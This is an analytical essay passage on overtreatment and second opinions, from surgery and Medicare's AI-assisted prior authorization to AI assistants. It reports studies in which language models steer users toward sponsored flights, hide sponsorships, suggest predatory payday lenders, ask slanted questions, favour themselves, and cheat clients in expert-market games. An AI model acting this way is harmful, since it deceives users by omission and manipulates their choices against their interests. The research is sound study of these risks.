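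In 1974, Eugene McCarthy and Geraldine Widmer reported early results from New York on 1,356 patients whose surgeons had recommended an operation. Some were required to get a second opinion and others chose to. The second surgeon did not confirm the recommendation for 18% of those required to get one and 30% of those who volunteered. The rate was higher among volunteers probably because people with doubts are more likely to seek a second opinion.

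In 1976 a congressional subcommittee applied the lower figure to the whole country. It concluded that American surgeons had performed 2.4 million unnecessary operations in 1974, which cost nearly $4 billion and caused 11,900 deaths. The American Medical Association disputed this estimate, which assumes that the second surgeon was always right.

An older study of tonsils shows why that assumption is doubtful. In 1934 the American Child Health Association examined 1,000 New York schoolchildren, of whom 611 had already had their tonsils removed. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended the operation for 174 of them. A second group of doctors examined the remaining 215 and recommended it for 99 more. A third group then recommended it for nearly half of those who were left. If the programmes of the 1970s had also sought second opinions for patients whom surgeons had turned away, they might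 have found many "missed" operations too.

A second opinion can also confirm a mistake. Most of the cardiologists whom Cutler and colleagues surveyed would have recommended a defibrillator against the guidelines, so a patient who consulted two of them would often have received the same bad advice from both.

### Changed opinions and deterrence

A surgeon who knows that a colleague will check the recommendation may not make it in the first place. Researchers call this a sentinel effect, and it doesn't show up in the number of unconfirmed operations. Suppose a new programme deters a share d of operations before any review takes place. The second surgeon fails to confirm a share n of the rest, and a share s of those patients then decide against surgery. The fraction of operations that remain is

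(1 − d)(1 − n·s)

Suppose second experts advise against 15% of the operations they review, and 60% of those patients then forgo surgery. The second opinions themselves prevent only 9% of the operations reviewed. If surgery falls by 20% overall, the prospect of review must have deterred about 12% of operations before they reached a second expert, so deterrence accounts for more than half of the fall.

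In the late 1970s, Massachusetts began requiring Medicaid patients to get a second opinion before any of eight common operations, though they could still go ahead if the second surgeon disagreed. Martin and colleagues (1982), in *Impact of a Mandatory Second-Opinion Program on Medicaid Surgery Rates*, estimated that these operations fell by about 20%. Some of that fall may have occurred because the requirement deterred patients rather than surgeons. A second appointment can mean missing a day's work or taking a long bus ride, which could put off people who needed the operation as well as people who didn't.

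A randomised trial can measure the total effect because it counts every operation, not just those that reach a second doctor. In *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (2004) matched 36 hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico into similar pairs. In one randomly chosen hospital of each pair, doctors had to get a second opinion, based on the best available evidence, before any non-emergency caesarean. Thirty-four hospitals, with 149,276 deliveries, completed the trial.

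The researchers had hoped to reduce caesareans by a quarter, but the rate fell by 7.3% relative to the other hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 14.5%). Most of the change was in caesareans that doctors decided on during labour, which fell by 12.6%, or 22 per 1,000 deliveries. Mothers and babies did no worse, and mothers were equally satisfied with their care, so the policy apparently didn't prevent many necessary operations.

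In *Preventing unnecessary caesarean sections*, a comment published alongside the trial, Porter and Bhattacharya (2004) called the benefit "marginal". That seems fair, given that the policy requires a second opinion before every non-emergency caesarean. One possible reason for the small effect is that doctors who work together tend to share habits, as the cardiologists who changed hospitals did. The policy may also be hardest to introduce in private hospitals. According to S. London's summary of the trial for the Guttmacher Institute, 87% of those asked thought it feasible in public hospitals but only 41% in private ones.

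### When clients shop around

Clients can also get a second opinion without anyone requiring it, and the threat of this can restrain an expert. Suppose an honest recommendation earns a dentist $50 and an unnecessary filling earns $100. A client who hears that he needs the filling seeks a second opinion with probability s. The second dentist is honest with probability h, in which case the client leaves and the first dentist earns nothing. Recommending the filling then earns on average

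100(1 − s·h)

This is less than $50 only if s·h is more than one half. If 70% of dentists are honest, a dishonest dentist is better off telling the truth only if at least 72% of clients check.

Clients are unlikely to seek second opinions very often, because they take time and money. They are also least worth buying where most dentists are honest, since the first opinion is probably right. Shopping around can therefore limit overtreatment but probably can't eliminate it. Where nearly all dentists overtreat, a second opinion is useless because the second dentist will probably recommend unnecessary treatment too.

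In a laboratory market for expert services, Wanda Mimra, Alexander Rasch and Christian Waibel found that overtreatment fell significantly when clients could pay to consult another expert (*Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services*, 2016). Outside the laboratory, the Swiss dentists hardly changed their advice when the patient mentioned an online second opinion. Perhaps they didn't expect an online dentist to contradict them, or didn't expect the patient to go elsewhere if one did.

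### Checks by the payer

Insurers have a stronger reason than insured patients to check whether a service is necessary, because they pay most of the bill. An insurer or its contractor does this through utilization review. When the review happens before treatment, it is called prior authorization, and the insurer won't pay if the reviewer decides the service is unnecessary.

Prior authorization clearly reduces use. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (2023), by Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues, studied Medicare's drug insurance, in which the government randomly assigns many low-income people to a default plan. Plans differ in which drugs require authorization, so the researchers could compare similar people under different rules. Requiring authorization for a drug reduced its use by about 27%. Roughly half of the people who would otherwise have taken the drug got a related one instead,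 and the other half got neither.

Authorization rules reduced drug spending by $96 per person per year, or 3.6%, and added only about $10 in paperwork costs. These figures don't account for any health benefits patients lost by not getting the drugs. The rules are worthwhile only if those benefits were worth less than about $86 per person per year.

From around 2010, Medicare also had private auditors look for patients whom hospitals had admitted unnecessarily, when they could have treated them more cheaply as outpatients, and make the hospitals return the money. Maggie Shi found in *Monitoring for Waste* (2024) that each dollar Medicare spent on these audits saved it $24 to $29. Only a minority of the savings came from money the auditors recovered. Most came from the sentinel effect, this time on a much larger scale, as hospitals admitted fewer patients.

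Shi tested whether the audits had deterred necessary care by using a 2013 rule that mostly protected stays from audit if they were expected to last past two midnights. A patient who arrives at the emergency department at 11 p.m. passes the first midnight an hour later, but one who arrives at 1 a.m. doesn't reach it for almost a day. Admitting the second patient therefore carried a higher risk of audit, although the two should be equally ill. Hospitals became less likely to admit people who arrived just after midnight, and Shi found no evidence that these patients' health suffered. Hospitals did spend money on compliance, mostly at the start and partly on software for judging whether an admission is necessary.

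These results are more reassuring than those of the drug study because they include patients' health outcomes. But they concern people who were on the borderline of admission and still received care in the hospital, whereas a patient whose insurer refuses a drug or an operation may get no treatment.

### A reviewer who earns more by refusing

The auditors Shi studied kept a percentage of the money they recovered, which gave them a financial interest in finding mistakes. Hospitals appealed so many of their decisions that in 2014 Medicare offered to settle pending cases for 68% of the disputed amount. The appeals don't prove that the auditors were too strict, since hospitals also had a financial interest in appealing. Neither fee-for-service payments to surgeons nor a share of the savings for reviewers depends directly on what the patient needs, so surgeons have a financial reason to recommend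 procedures and reviewers have one to reject them.

Medicare is now testing a similar arrangement before treatment. Its traditional programme had rarely used prior authorization, which applied to less than 1% of spending on doctors' and outpatient services in 2023, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, introduced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model is due to run until the end of 2031 and covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. One company in each state reviews the requests, and CMS encourages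 these companies to use artificial intelligence.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the procedure. A doctor in Ohio who wants to give a Medicare patient a steroid injection can ask the contractor for approval. The doctor should normally hear back within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days. The contractor has to apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, and a clinician must review the request before the contractor refuses it on medical grounds. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. Doctors may also skip the request, but then the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

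For a refusal that stands, the contractor earns

0.25 × B × (1 − D) × Q

B is the average amount Medicare pays for the service in that area. D is the share of such claims that Medicare already denied as unnecessary in 2025, so that contractors don't earn money from savings that existed before. Q depends on the contractor's quality score and can be 100%, 95% or 90%. Suppose the service costs Medicare $1,000 and D is 10%:

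| Decision | Contractor's payment |
|---|---|
| Approves the request | $0 |
| Refuses, with the best quality score | $225 |
| Refuses, with the worst quality score | $202.50 |
| Refuses, but the doctor resubmits successfully or wins an appeal | $0 |

The quality score does little to restrain contractors, because it changes their payment by at most a tenth. A contractor that refused 12% more requests would earn slightly more even if its score fell from the best category to the worst.

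Taking back the contractor's fee after a successful appeal is a better safeguard, but it works only if someone appeals. In private Medicare plans in 2023, patients and doctors appealed fewer than one in eight refusals, even though more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. A contractor whose refusal is reversed loses only the fee and the cost of handling the case, so refusing a doubtful request can still be profitable if enough doctors don't appeal.

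The rules also exempt doctors from asking for permission once they have submitted at least ten requests and had 90% of them approved. The first exemptions were due in July 2026. They should save a lot of paperwork, but the contractor decides who qualifies and can't earn anything from an exempt doctor.

Paying reviewers a flat fee for each review would remove their financial reason to refuse procedures. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare already reimburses the regional companies that process its ordinary claims for their reviews. But a reviewer on a flat fee has less reason to look hard for waste and might approve everything to save time.

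### WISeR's first months

The programme started badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and refusals, as well as reports of harm to patients. A later batch of records included letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors. Hanson reports that the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters, and the Ohio contractor still had no working website for requests a month after the planned date. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at the Washington contractor.

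The contractors in New Jersey and Arizona replied that these were mostly technical problems caused by a rushed start, and that they had largely fixed them. The letters don't show whether anyone lost care they needed. In April, Washington hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Only 16 hospitals took part in that survey, and hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses to pay, but the delays they reported are consistent with CMS's own letters.

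Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the programme's effects in October 2026. University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* explains that they compared traditional Medicare patients in the six states with those in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the raw changes:

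| Services | WISeR states | Other states | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% | −15% |
| Other services in the programme | −22% | −4% | about −20% |
| Services that CMS planned to include but didn't | −2% | +5% | not significant |

The last row shows the services that CMS left out. If something else had reduced care in the six states, it should have affected these services too. Their use did fall by about 7% relative to other states, so another cause might account for a small part of the effect, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

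The reduction in injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the reduction in other services shrank only from 21% to 18%. Delays could explain much of the initial reduction, even if the programme prevented no procedures. If every patient had waited three weeks longer, 3 of the first quarter's 13 weeks of procedures would have moved into the second quarter, reducing first-quarter use by 23%. Use should then have returned to normal in the second quarter, unless the delays kept growing. It stayed below normal, so the programme probably did prevent some procedures, especially among the other services.

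Doctors may also have learned what to write on the form. Barnett suggested that they were adapting quickly, and that the extra work might eventually make little difference to who gets care. Neprash added that the study can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary (Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026)). The study also can't show what the AI contributed, because an ordinary prior authorization programme might have had the same effect.

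The financial savings may be small at first because reviewers can refuse a treatment but can't lower its price. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the services in the programme, and that this spending has grown largely because of higher prices.

Congress is divided over the programme. In May 2026 GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut off its funding, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a repeal. The House bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to end the programme.

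## Do AI assistants steer users towards particular services?

An AI assistant can recommend a product, a human professional or more of its own work, and the company that runs it may earn more from some of these recommendations than others. OpenAI began putting advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026. To test whether sponsorship changes an assistant's advice, researchers have given language models a sponsor and compared what they recommend. They have also looked for biases that appear without a sponsor.

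### Models with a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues tested 23 models from seven families for *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). The oldest was GPT-3.5, and the newest were late-2025 models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4.1 Fast.

In the main experiment, each model acted as a travel assistant on a flight booking website. Its instructions were to prioritise flights from three sponsoring airlines, but they did not require it to recommend them. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two similar flights. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699.

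Eighteen of the 23 models suggested the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

The models were partly doing what the website asked, and the experiment doesn't show that a model would favour a sponsor on its own initiative. But when Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, many models suggested the cheap flight more often. These models gave different advice about the same two flights depending on whose interests they were told to serve. The experiment comes closer to McGuire's definition of inducement than most studies of doctors do, because it compares the advice with what the same adviser recommends when working for the client.

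The extra instruction didn't work on every model. For reasons that aren't clear, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly suggested the sponsored flight more often when given it, in many cases over 90% of the time.

Richer customers got worse advice. On average, the models suggested the sponsored flight to 64% of customers with jobs such as neurosurgeon or senior attorney, and to 49% of those with jobs such as warehouse worker. Their reasons for travelling may explain some of this gap, because the richer customers were going to concerts or on holiday, while the poorer ones were dealing with family emergencies and urgent problems at home.

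To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues told them how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn (1%, 10% or 20% of the fare). They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

P = σ(α + β·(c_n − c_s)/w + γ·r·c_s)

P is the probability of suggesting the sponsored flight, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The sponsored flight costs c_s, the other flight costs c_n, w is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate. A large β means that the model's suggestion depends heavily on how much the higher fare would hurt this customer, and a large γ means that it depends heavily on how much the website would earn.

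Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was inconsistent. A doctor in the McGuire–Pauly model pushes a service harder when the margin rises. The language models seem to have followed an instruction to favour sponsors largely regardless of the size of the commission, although some already chose the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have raised the rate.

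### Seven conflicts of interest

The choice between two flights is one of seven situations that Wu and colleagues tested. In four of the others, the customer had already picked an airline that had no sponsorship deal and asked to book. The last two did not involve flights, and the researchers tested them on ten of the models.

| What the user wants | What would serve the company | How often models did it |
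|---|---|---|
| A suggestion from two similar flights | Suggest the expensive sponsored one | Over half the time for 18 of 23 models |
| To book a chosen flight | Bring up a sponsored alternative | GPT-5.1 88%, Grok 4.1 Fast 100% |
| To book a chosen flight | Describe the sponsored flight more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast 95%, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never |
| To book a chosen flight | Hide that the alternative is sponsored | 65% on average |
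| To book a chosen flight | Hide the alternative's price | 21% on average |
| Help with a maths problem | Promote a paid study service | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, GPT-5.1 never |
| Advice on an urgent money problem | Suggest a payday lender | At least 60% for nine of ten models |

The figures for favourable descriptions and hidden details cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so the models steered customers by what they emphasised and left out. Hiding the price was mainly a problem with older or weaker models such as GPT-3.5, but hiding the sponsorship was common even among the newest ones. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to mention it 98% of the time. The instructions didn't tell the models to reveal or conceal the sponsorship, so a developer might be able to fix this by adding one sentence.

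The maths problem was the one task the assistant could complete by itself. Its instructions were to promote three sponsors, all study services, when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. All ten models tried to solve the problem every time, so none withheld the answer to send the student to a sponsor. But many also recommended a sponsor. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 39% of replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

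A student who has just received a full solution doesn't need to pay for another one, so the models were promoting sponsors more than their instructions required. A kinder reading is that the student might want help with the next problem. Models usually promoted sponsors more often when they could reason before replying. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 13% to 74%.

The instructions about payday lenders contained the same condition. The users included someone who needed money for a brother's insulin and someone who had gambled away his savings. Payday loans are short-term and very expensive, and Wu and colleagues chose two lenders that the models identified as predatory. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested these lenders at most 1% of the time.

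A model that did well in one situation often did badly in another. GPT-5.1 never promoted the study services but usually suggested the lenders, while Claude 4.5 Opus avoided the lenders but almost always hid the airline's sponsorship. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that passes one such test is safe to use with sponsors.

### Ads in deployed assistants

Real advertising may not work like these experiments. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT shows its ads below the answer and separate from it. If the sponsor has no influence on the answer, the ad is more like one beside a newspaper article than like advice from a dentist who is paid for the treatment they recommend.

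Ads can also come from the outside tools that an assistant calls, for example to search for products. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues looked for ads in tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to other services. Of 101,363 open servers offering such tools, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of ads. This is a lower bound, because the researchers couldn't see inside servers that require a login.

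Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads Pouryousef and colleagues found carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Even when an ad is properly labelled, the label goes to the model, and the user sees it only if the model passes it on. The models in the flight experiment usually didn't mention the sponsorship, though they also had instructions to favour the sponsor. Pouryousef and colleagues did not test what assistants tell users about the ads in their tools.

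### Steering by asking the wrong question

An assistant can also influence a choice through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated shoppers who answered one question truthfully. A separate recommender, which had no information about which product had a sponsor, then chose a product from the catalogue based on the shopper's answer.

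Suppose a user is choosing between two pairs of headphones, and the platform earns money on pair B. The scores and prices below come from one of Li's examples, with the first feature labelled "sound" here.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9 | 4 |
| Comfort | 4 | 10 |
| Battery life | 6 | 6 |
| Price | 103 | 114 |

Li scored how well product a suits a shopper as

U(a) = θ1·v1/10 + θ2·v2/10 + θ3·v3/10 − (p − p_min)/400

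where v1 to v3 are the product's scores, θ1 to θ3 are the weights that the shopper gives to each feature, p is the price and p_min is the price of the cheaper product. Take a shopper who gives sound a weight of 0.68, comfort 0.22 and battery life 0.10. Pair A is worth 0.760 to this shopper and pair B only 0.525.

A fair assistant would ask the shopper whether sound or comfort matters more. If it asks about comfort and battery life instead, the shopper answers "comfort" and the recommender picks pair B. Nobody has lied, and the recommendation fits everything the shopper said.

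Li had a recent OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol, write the questions in 40 cases under three sets of instructions. With neutral instructions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. When the instructions mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product but asked the model to stay helpful, the share was still 40%. It rose to 70% only when the instructions told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. Those last instructions made the outcome worse for the shopper in 12 of the 40 cases and better in none.

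The mild instruction therefore had no effect in Li's test, whereas a mild instruction had a large effect on most of the models that chose flights. The tests differ in too many ways to say why. Li used a newer model, explicitly asked it to remain helpful and let it influence only the question. Li's cases also all follow the same simple pattern, so the result is weak evidence that assistants in general would ask fair questions.

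The experiment does show that such steering would be hard to catch. A second AI model checked 20 of the recommendations that followed a slanted question and judged all 20 consistent with the shopper's answer, including five that served the shopper clearly worse than the alternative. A separate check tested whether the question had covered the real trade-off, and all 20 cases failed. An auditor would have to examine the questions as well as the advice.

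Li's shoppers were simulated, but real people also respond to a chatbot's sales talk. Li describes two experiments by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, in which a chatbot that promoted sponsored e-books got far more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. The researchers also tested whether people would rather keep the book or have a dollar, and found no significant sign that the chatbot's customers valued their books less.

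### Favouring AI without a sponsor

Assistants might also favour their developers' interests without being told to, much as the Canadian fund advisers believed in the expensive funds they sold. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked 11 models for advice on what to study, which career to pursue, what business to start and where to invest. AI appeared in 75% of the models' top-five lists, usually in first place.

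This may be good advice, since AI is a growing industry. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore also asked the models to estimate figures that could be checked. Using American government records, they matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. Changing only the job title to an AI one raised the predicted salary by about 10%, although the real difference between the matched jobs was under 3%. The models similarly overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI courses award compared with other computing courses.

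All 11 models had this bias in both tests. The bias concerns AI as a field. It could lead someone to choose the wrong degree, but the study doesn't show that an assistant would tell a user to rely on AI when a lawyer or doctor would do better.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, come closer to that question. In 2024 they asked eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. All eight gave the human experts higher ratings on average. They then showed the models ten past predictions by each and asked which one they would bet on. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the more accurate one in half of the trials. Always betting on the more accurate one would therefore have meant choosing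 the algorithm half the time, but when the task was predicting students' performance, for example, the models chose it about 70% of the time.

Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models from the GPT-5, Llama-4 and Claude 4.5 families. These models were much better at picking the stronger predictor, and their remaining preference for algorithms in the bets was of borderline significance. Their stated trust had shifted from favouring humans to roughly neutral, with algorithms now more often rated higher. If a bias can shrink or change direction in 18 months, the flight experiment may also be a poor guide to the assistants people use at the end of 2026.

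Models may also prefer themselves to their competitors. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of AI models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 overwhelmingly matched the positive words with their own names. GPT-4o showed no such preference without the usual opening instructions that name the model. The preference returned when the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and switched to Gemini when they told it that it was Gemini.

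The preference also appeared, more weakly, in business advice. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate security software, a medical chatbot, and job candidates who had praised one model. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave a higher rating to the option connected with the model they had been told they were. The gaps were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, which would probably tip only a close decision. But commercial chatbots' instructions normally include the chatbot's name, and telling the models to be neutral hardly reduced the preference.

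An assistant's preference for its own work could matter more. Lehr and colleagues cite studies in which models rated their own writing and judgments above those of other models. Some of this preference may reflect real differences in quality, but models still favoured their own judgments after researchers accounted for those differences. Trabelsi and colleagues cite research in which models acting as judges tended to favour AI-generated content. An assistant with this bias might sincerely tell users that they don't need to hire a professional. It would then resemble the cardiologists who overrate intensive treatment, and removing the developer's financial interest wouldn't correct its advice.

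### Language models as expert sellers

In all of these tests, someone other than the assistant provides the product. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's market game, the seller both diagnoses the client's problem and treats it, more like a mechanic or a dentist. Erlei and Meub had copies of GPT-5.1 play both sellers and clients. They gave some sellers no goal and told others either to maximise their own profit, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the total earnings of seller and client.

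When sellers faced no liability and clients couldn't check the treatment, sellers without a stated goal cheated just as the profit-maximising ones did. They planned to give every client the small treatment and charge for the big one. The other two goals nearly eliminated cheating, apart from some overtreatment by sellers with the fairness goal.

These sellers may have cheated because they treated the task as a game. Their instructions called the participants "Player A" and "Player B" and told them to find a strategy, so the same model might behave better when a real person asks it for advice. But human players also know it is a game, and most of them don't cheat. When Erlei had human sellers play a single round for real money, only 15% to 20% chose to overcharge, and about 70% planned to treat every client honestly.

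Playing 16 rounds didn't make the GPT-5.1 sellers more honest. Competition brought prices down, and the client models bought from almost any seller whose prices were low enough, regardless of whether those prices gave the seller a reason to cheat. In one version, where sellers maximised profit and clients could recognise them, the four clients together earned $55 when they could have earned $102 by staying out of the market.

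Giving the AI sellers better goals had side effects over 16 rounds. Those whose only goal was fairness overtreated far more often, apparently because a client with a small problem otherwise ended up better off than the seller. Some of the students in the original experiment seem to have done the same. AI sellers whose goal was to maximise total earnings treated clients well but charged too little. They lost $60 on average while clients gained $405, so a real business wouldn't keep using such an assistant for long.

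In Erlei's experiment, human sellers with human clients could let Claude 3.5 Sonnet set prices and choose treatments for them. In some versions, the sellers could also choose the model's goal. The experiment shows how much it matters whether clients can see that goal. The table gives the results without liability or verifiability. "Gains realised" is again the share of the possible trading profit that the players made.

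| Model's goal | Clients can see it | Gains realised | Average earnings per client | Average earnings per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller chooses | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Seller chooses | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the seller's profit | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the seller's profit | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When clients could see which goal each seller had chosen, the share who went to a profit-maximising model fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who went to one that maximised total earnings rose from 20% to 58%. Where every model served only the seller, disclosure reduced the share of clients who bought from any seller from 70% to 56%, and clients earned more on average as a result.

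Sellers earned the most with a selfish model whose goal was hidden, so they have little reason to disclose that goal voluntarily. Clients in the experiment could also rely on the disclosure because the researchers reported the model's actual goal, whereas a company's statement about its own assistant would be harder to trust.

### Work the assistant adds for itself

None of these experiments isolates the case most like an unnecessary filling, in which an assistant enlarges a task it will then carry out. For example, a coding assistant asked to fix one bug might also rewrite code that already worked, or a chatbot might end every answer by offering to do more. If the developer charges by usage, the extra work brings in money.

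The market game has the right structure for studying this question but the wrong incentives, because a seller whose work nobody can check earns more by overcharging than by doing unnecessary work. It is therefore weak evidence about an assistant whose developer earns more when the assistant actually does more work. In the maths experiment, the models did add something the student hadn't asked for, but they sent the student to another company.

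Counting unrequested work wouldn't settle the question either. Some of it is useful, as when an assistant fixing one bug notices a security hole next to it. Some may happen because the assistant misjudges what the user wants. A needless rewrite, like the Swiss dentists' needless fillings, could come from error or self-interest.

A better test could copy Fangwen Lu's study of Chinese doctors, who prescribed more expensive drugs to insured patients when they expected a share of the money. Researchers could give an assistant the same program to review in every trial, but tell it in half of them that a different company will do any work it recommends. Reviewers who don't know what the assistant was told would then judge how much of the work was necessary. If the assistant recommends less unnecessary work when a different company will do it, that would be good evidence of inducement.

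A negative result would be harder to interpret. A doctor knows how he is paid, but an assistant may have no information about its developer's prices. If the developer kept the versions that people used most, it could still have trained the assistant, deliberately or not, to suggest extra work. Such an assistant would recommend the same amount of work no matter who did it, so researchers would have to compare models trained under different business incentives to detect the effect.

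## Which causes and safeguards carry over to AI assistants?

A dentist who recommends a filling also collects the fee. When an AI assistant gives advice, the money goes to its developer, so revenue can affect the advice only through the developer's decisions, such as how to train the model, what instructions to give it and which versions to keep. A model can also learn bad habits that have nothing to do with revenue.

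Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, distinguishes two causes of flattery. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to reward agreement, so models learn to agree with users whatever the developer charges. A developer that earns more when users stay engaged also has a reason to encourage flattery, or at least not to correct it. The same may be true of unnecessary work. If raters prefer thorough answers, a model could learn to do more than users need even when the extra work costs the developer money.

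### Which causes have a counterpart?

The knowledge gap carries over most clearly. Someone who can't read code can see whether a program runs, but not whether the assistant needed to rewrite half of it, so the rewrite is a credence good. Lange adds that users can't see a developer's training data, tests or monitoring, so they can't check whether the system serves their interests.

Developers who charge by usage have the same kind of incentive as advisers paid per unit of service, since both earn more by providing more. But the experiments on steering don't show that this incentive leads assistants to add unnecessary work.

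The other causes mostly carry over by inference. At least some developers face income pressure. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes advertising as helping OpenAI cover its AI costs. In the McGuire–Pauly model, a poorer doctor induces more demand because each dollar matters more, and a developer short of money might similarly tolerate more steering of users. But the assistant itself has no lost income to make up, so the effect would appear when the developer changes its training or ads, not during a conversation.

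Spare capacity could have a similar effect. A developer with idle computer chips can produce extra answers cheaply, while one short of chips has a reason to keep answers brief. Unlike a cardiologist, who can see the gaps in his own diary, a model has no information about how busy the data centre is unless someone provides it.

Models have rated their own writing above that of other models, which is more direct evidence for a counterpart to sincere belief. It doesn't matter here whether a model believes anything, because users get the same advice either way.

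With AI assistants, fear of blame probably has the opposite effect and sends work to someone else. A doctor who fears a lawsuit orders another test, and often performs it too. A developer that fears one might also train its assistant to over-recommend, but by sending users to a doctor or lawyer they don't need.

Conscience restrains some doctors, and training a model to put users first may have a similar effect. In the flight experiment, an instruction to serve only the customer improved many models' suggestions. But a developer can retrain a model, whereas a hospital can't replace a doctor's conscience. Reputation should matter more to a large developer than to a single dentist, but bad advice damages it only if users notice. Licensing has no close counterpart. A doctor who operates needlessly can lose his licence, but an assistant generally has no licence, so any penalty has to fall on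 the developer.

### What each kind of revenue rewards

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue: advertising, consumer subscriptions, business products, and charges for usage by other companies' software. Developers usually measure usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a bug. The fix takes 20,000 tokens, and rewriting the surrounding code as well would take 100,000. The assistant's developer pays $5 per million tokens to run the model. It might charge users $15 per million tokens, charge them a fixed monthly subscription, or show one ad at $20 per thousand views. These prices are invented, and the table leaves out the subscription fee because it is the same in both cases.

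| Source of revenue | Developer's gain from the fix alone | Developer's gain from the fix and the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Subscription | −$0.10 | −$0.50 |
| Advertising | −$0.08 | −$0.48 |

A developer earns more from a needless rewrite only if it charges per token, as a doctor does under fee-for-service. A subscription works like capitation. The fee is fixed, so the developer is tempted to do too little, for instance by giving short answers or using a cheaper model. The developer also needs subscribers to renew, which rewards answers that people like and may encourage flattery.

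Advertising rewards longer conversations. An extra answer of 1,000 tokens costs this developer half a cent, but another ad shown with it brings in two cents. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reports that advertisers can pay OpenAI per view or per click. Payment per click could also reward steering a conversation towards things people can buy. OpenAI states that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

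Both per-token pricing and advertising are growing. Hale (2026), in *Today, the token economy is emerging*, reports that AI companies are moving to consumption-based pricing. ChatGPT's ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026, less than 200 days after their launch. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief as putting the rate at $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, though a holiday peak may not last.

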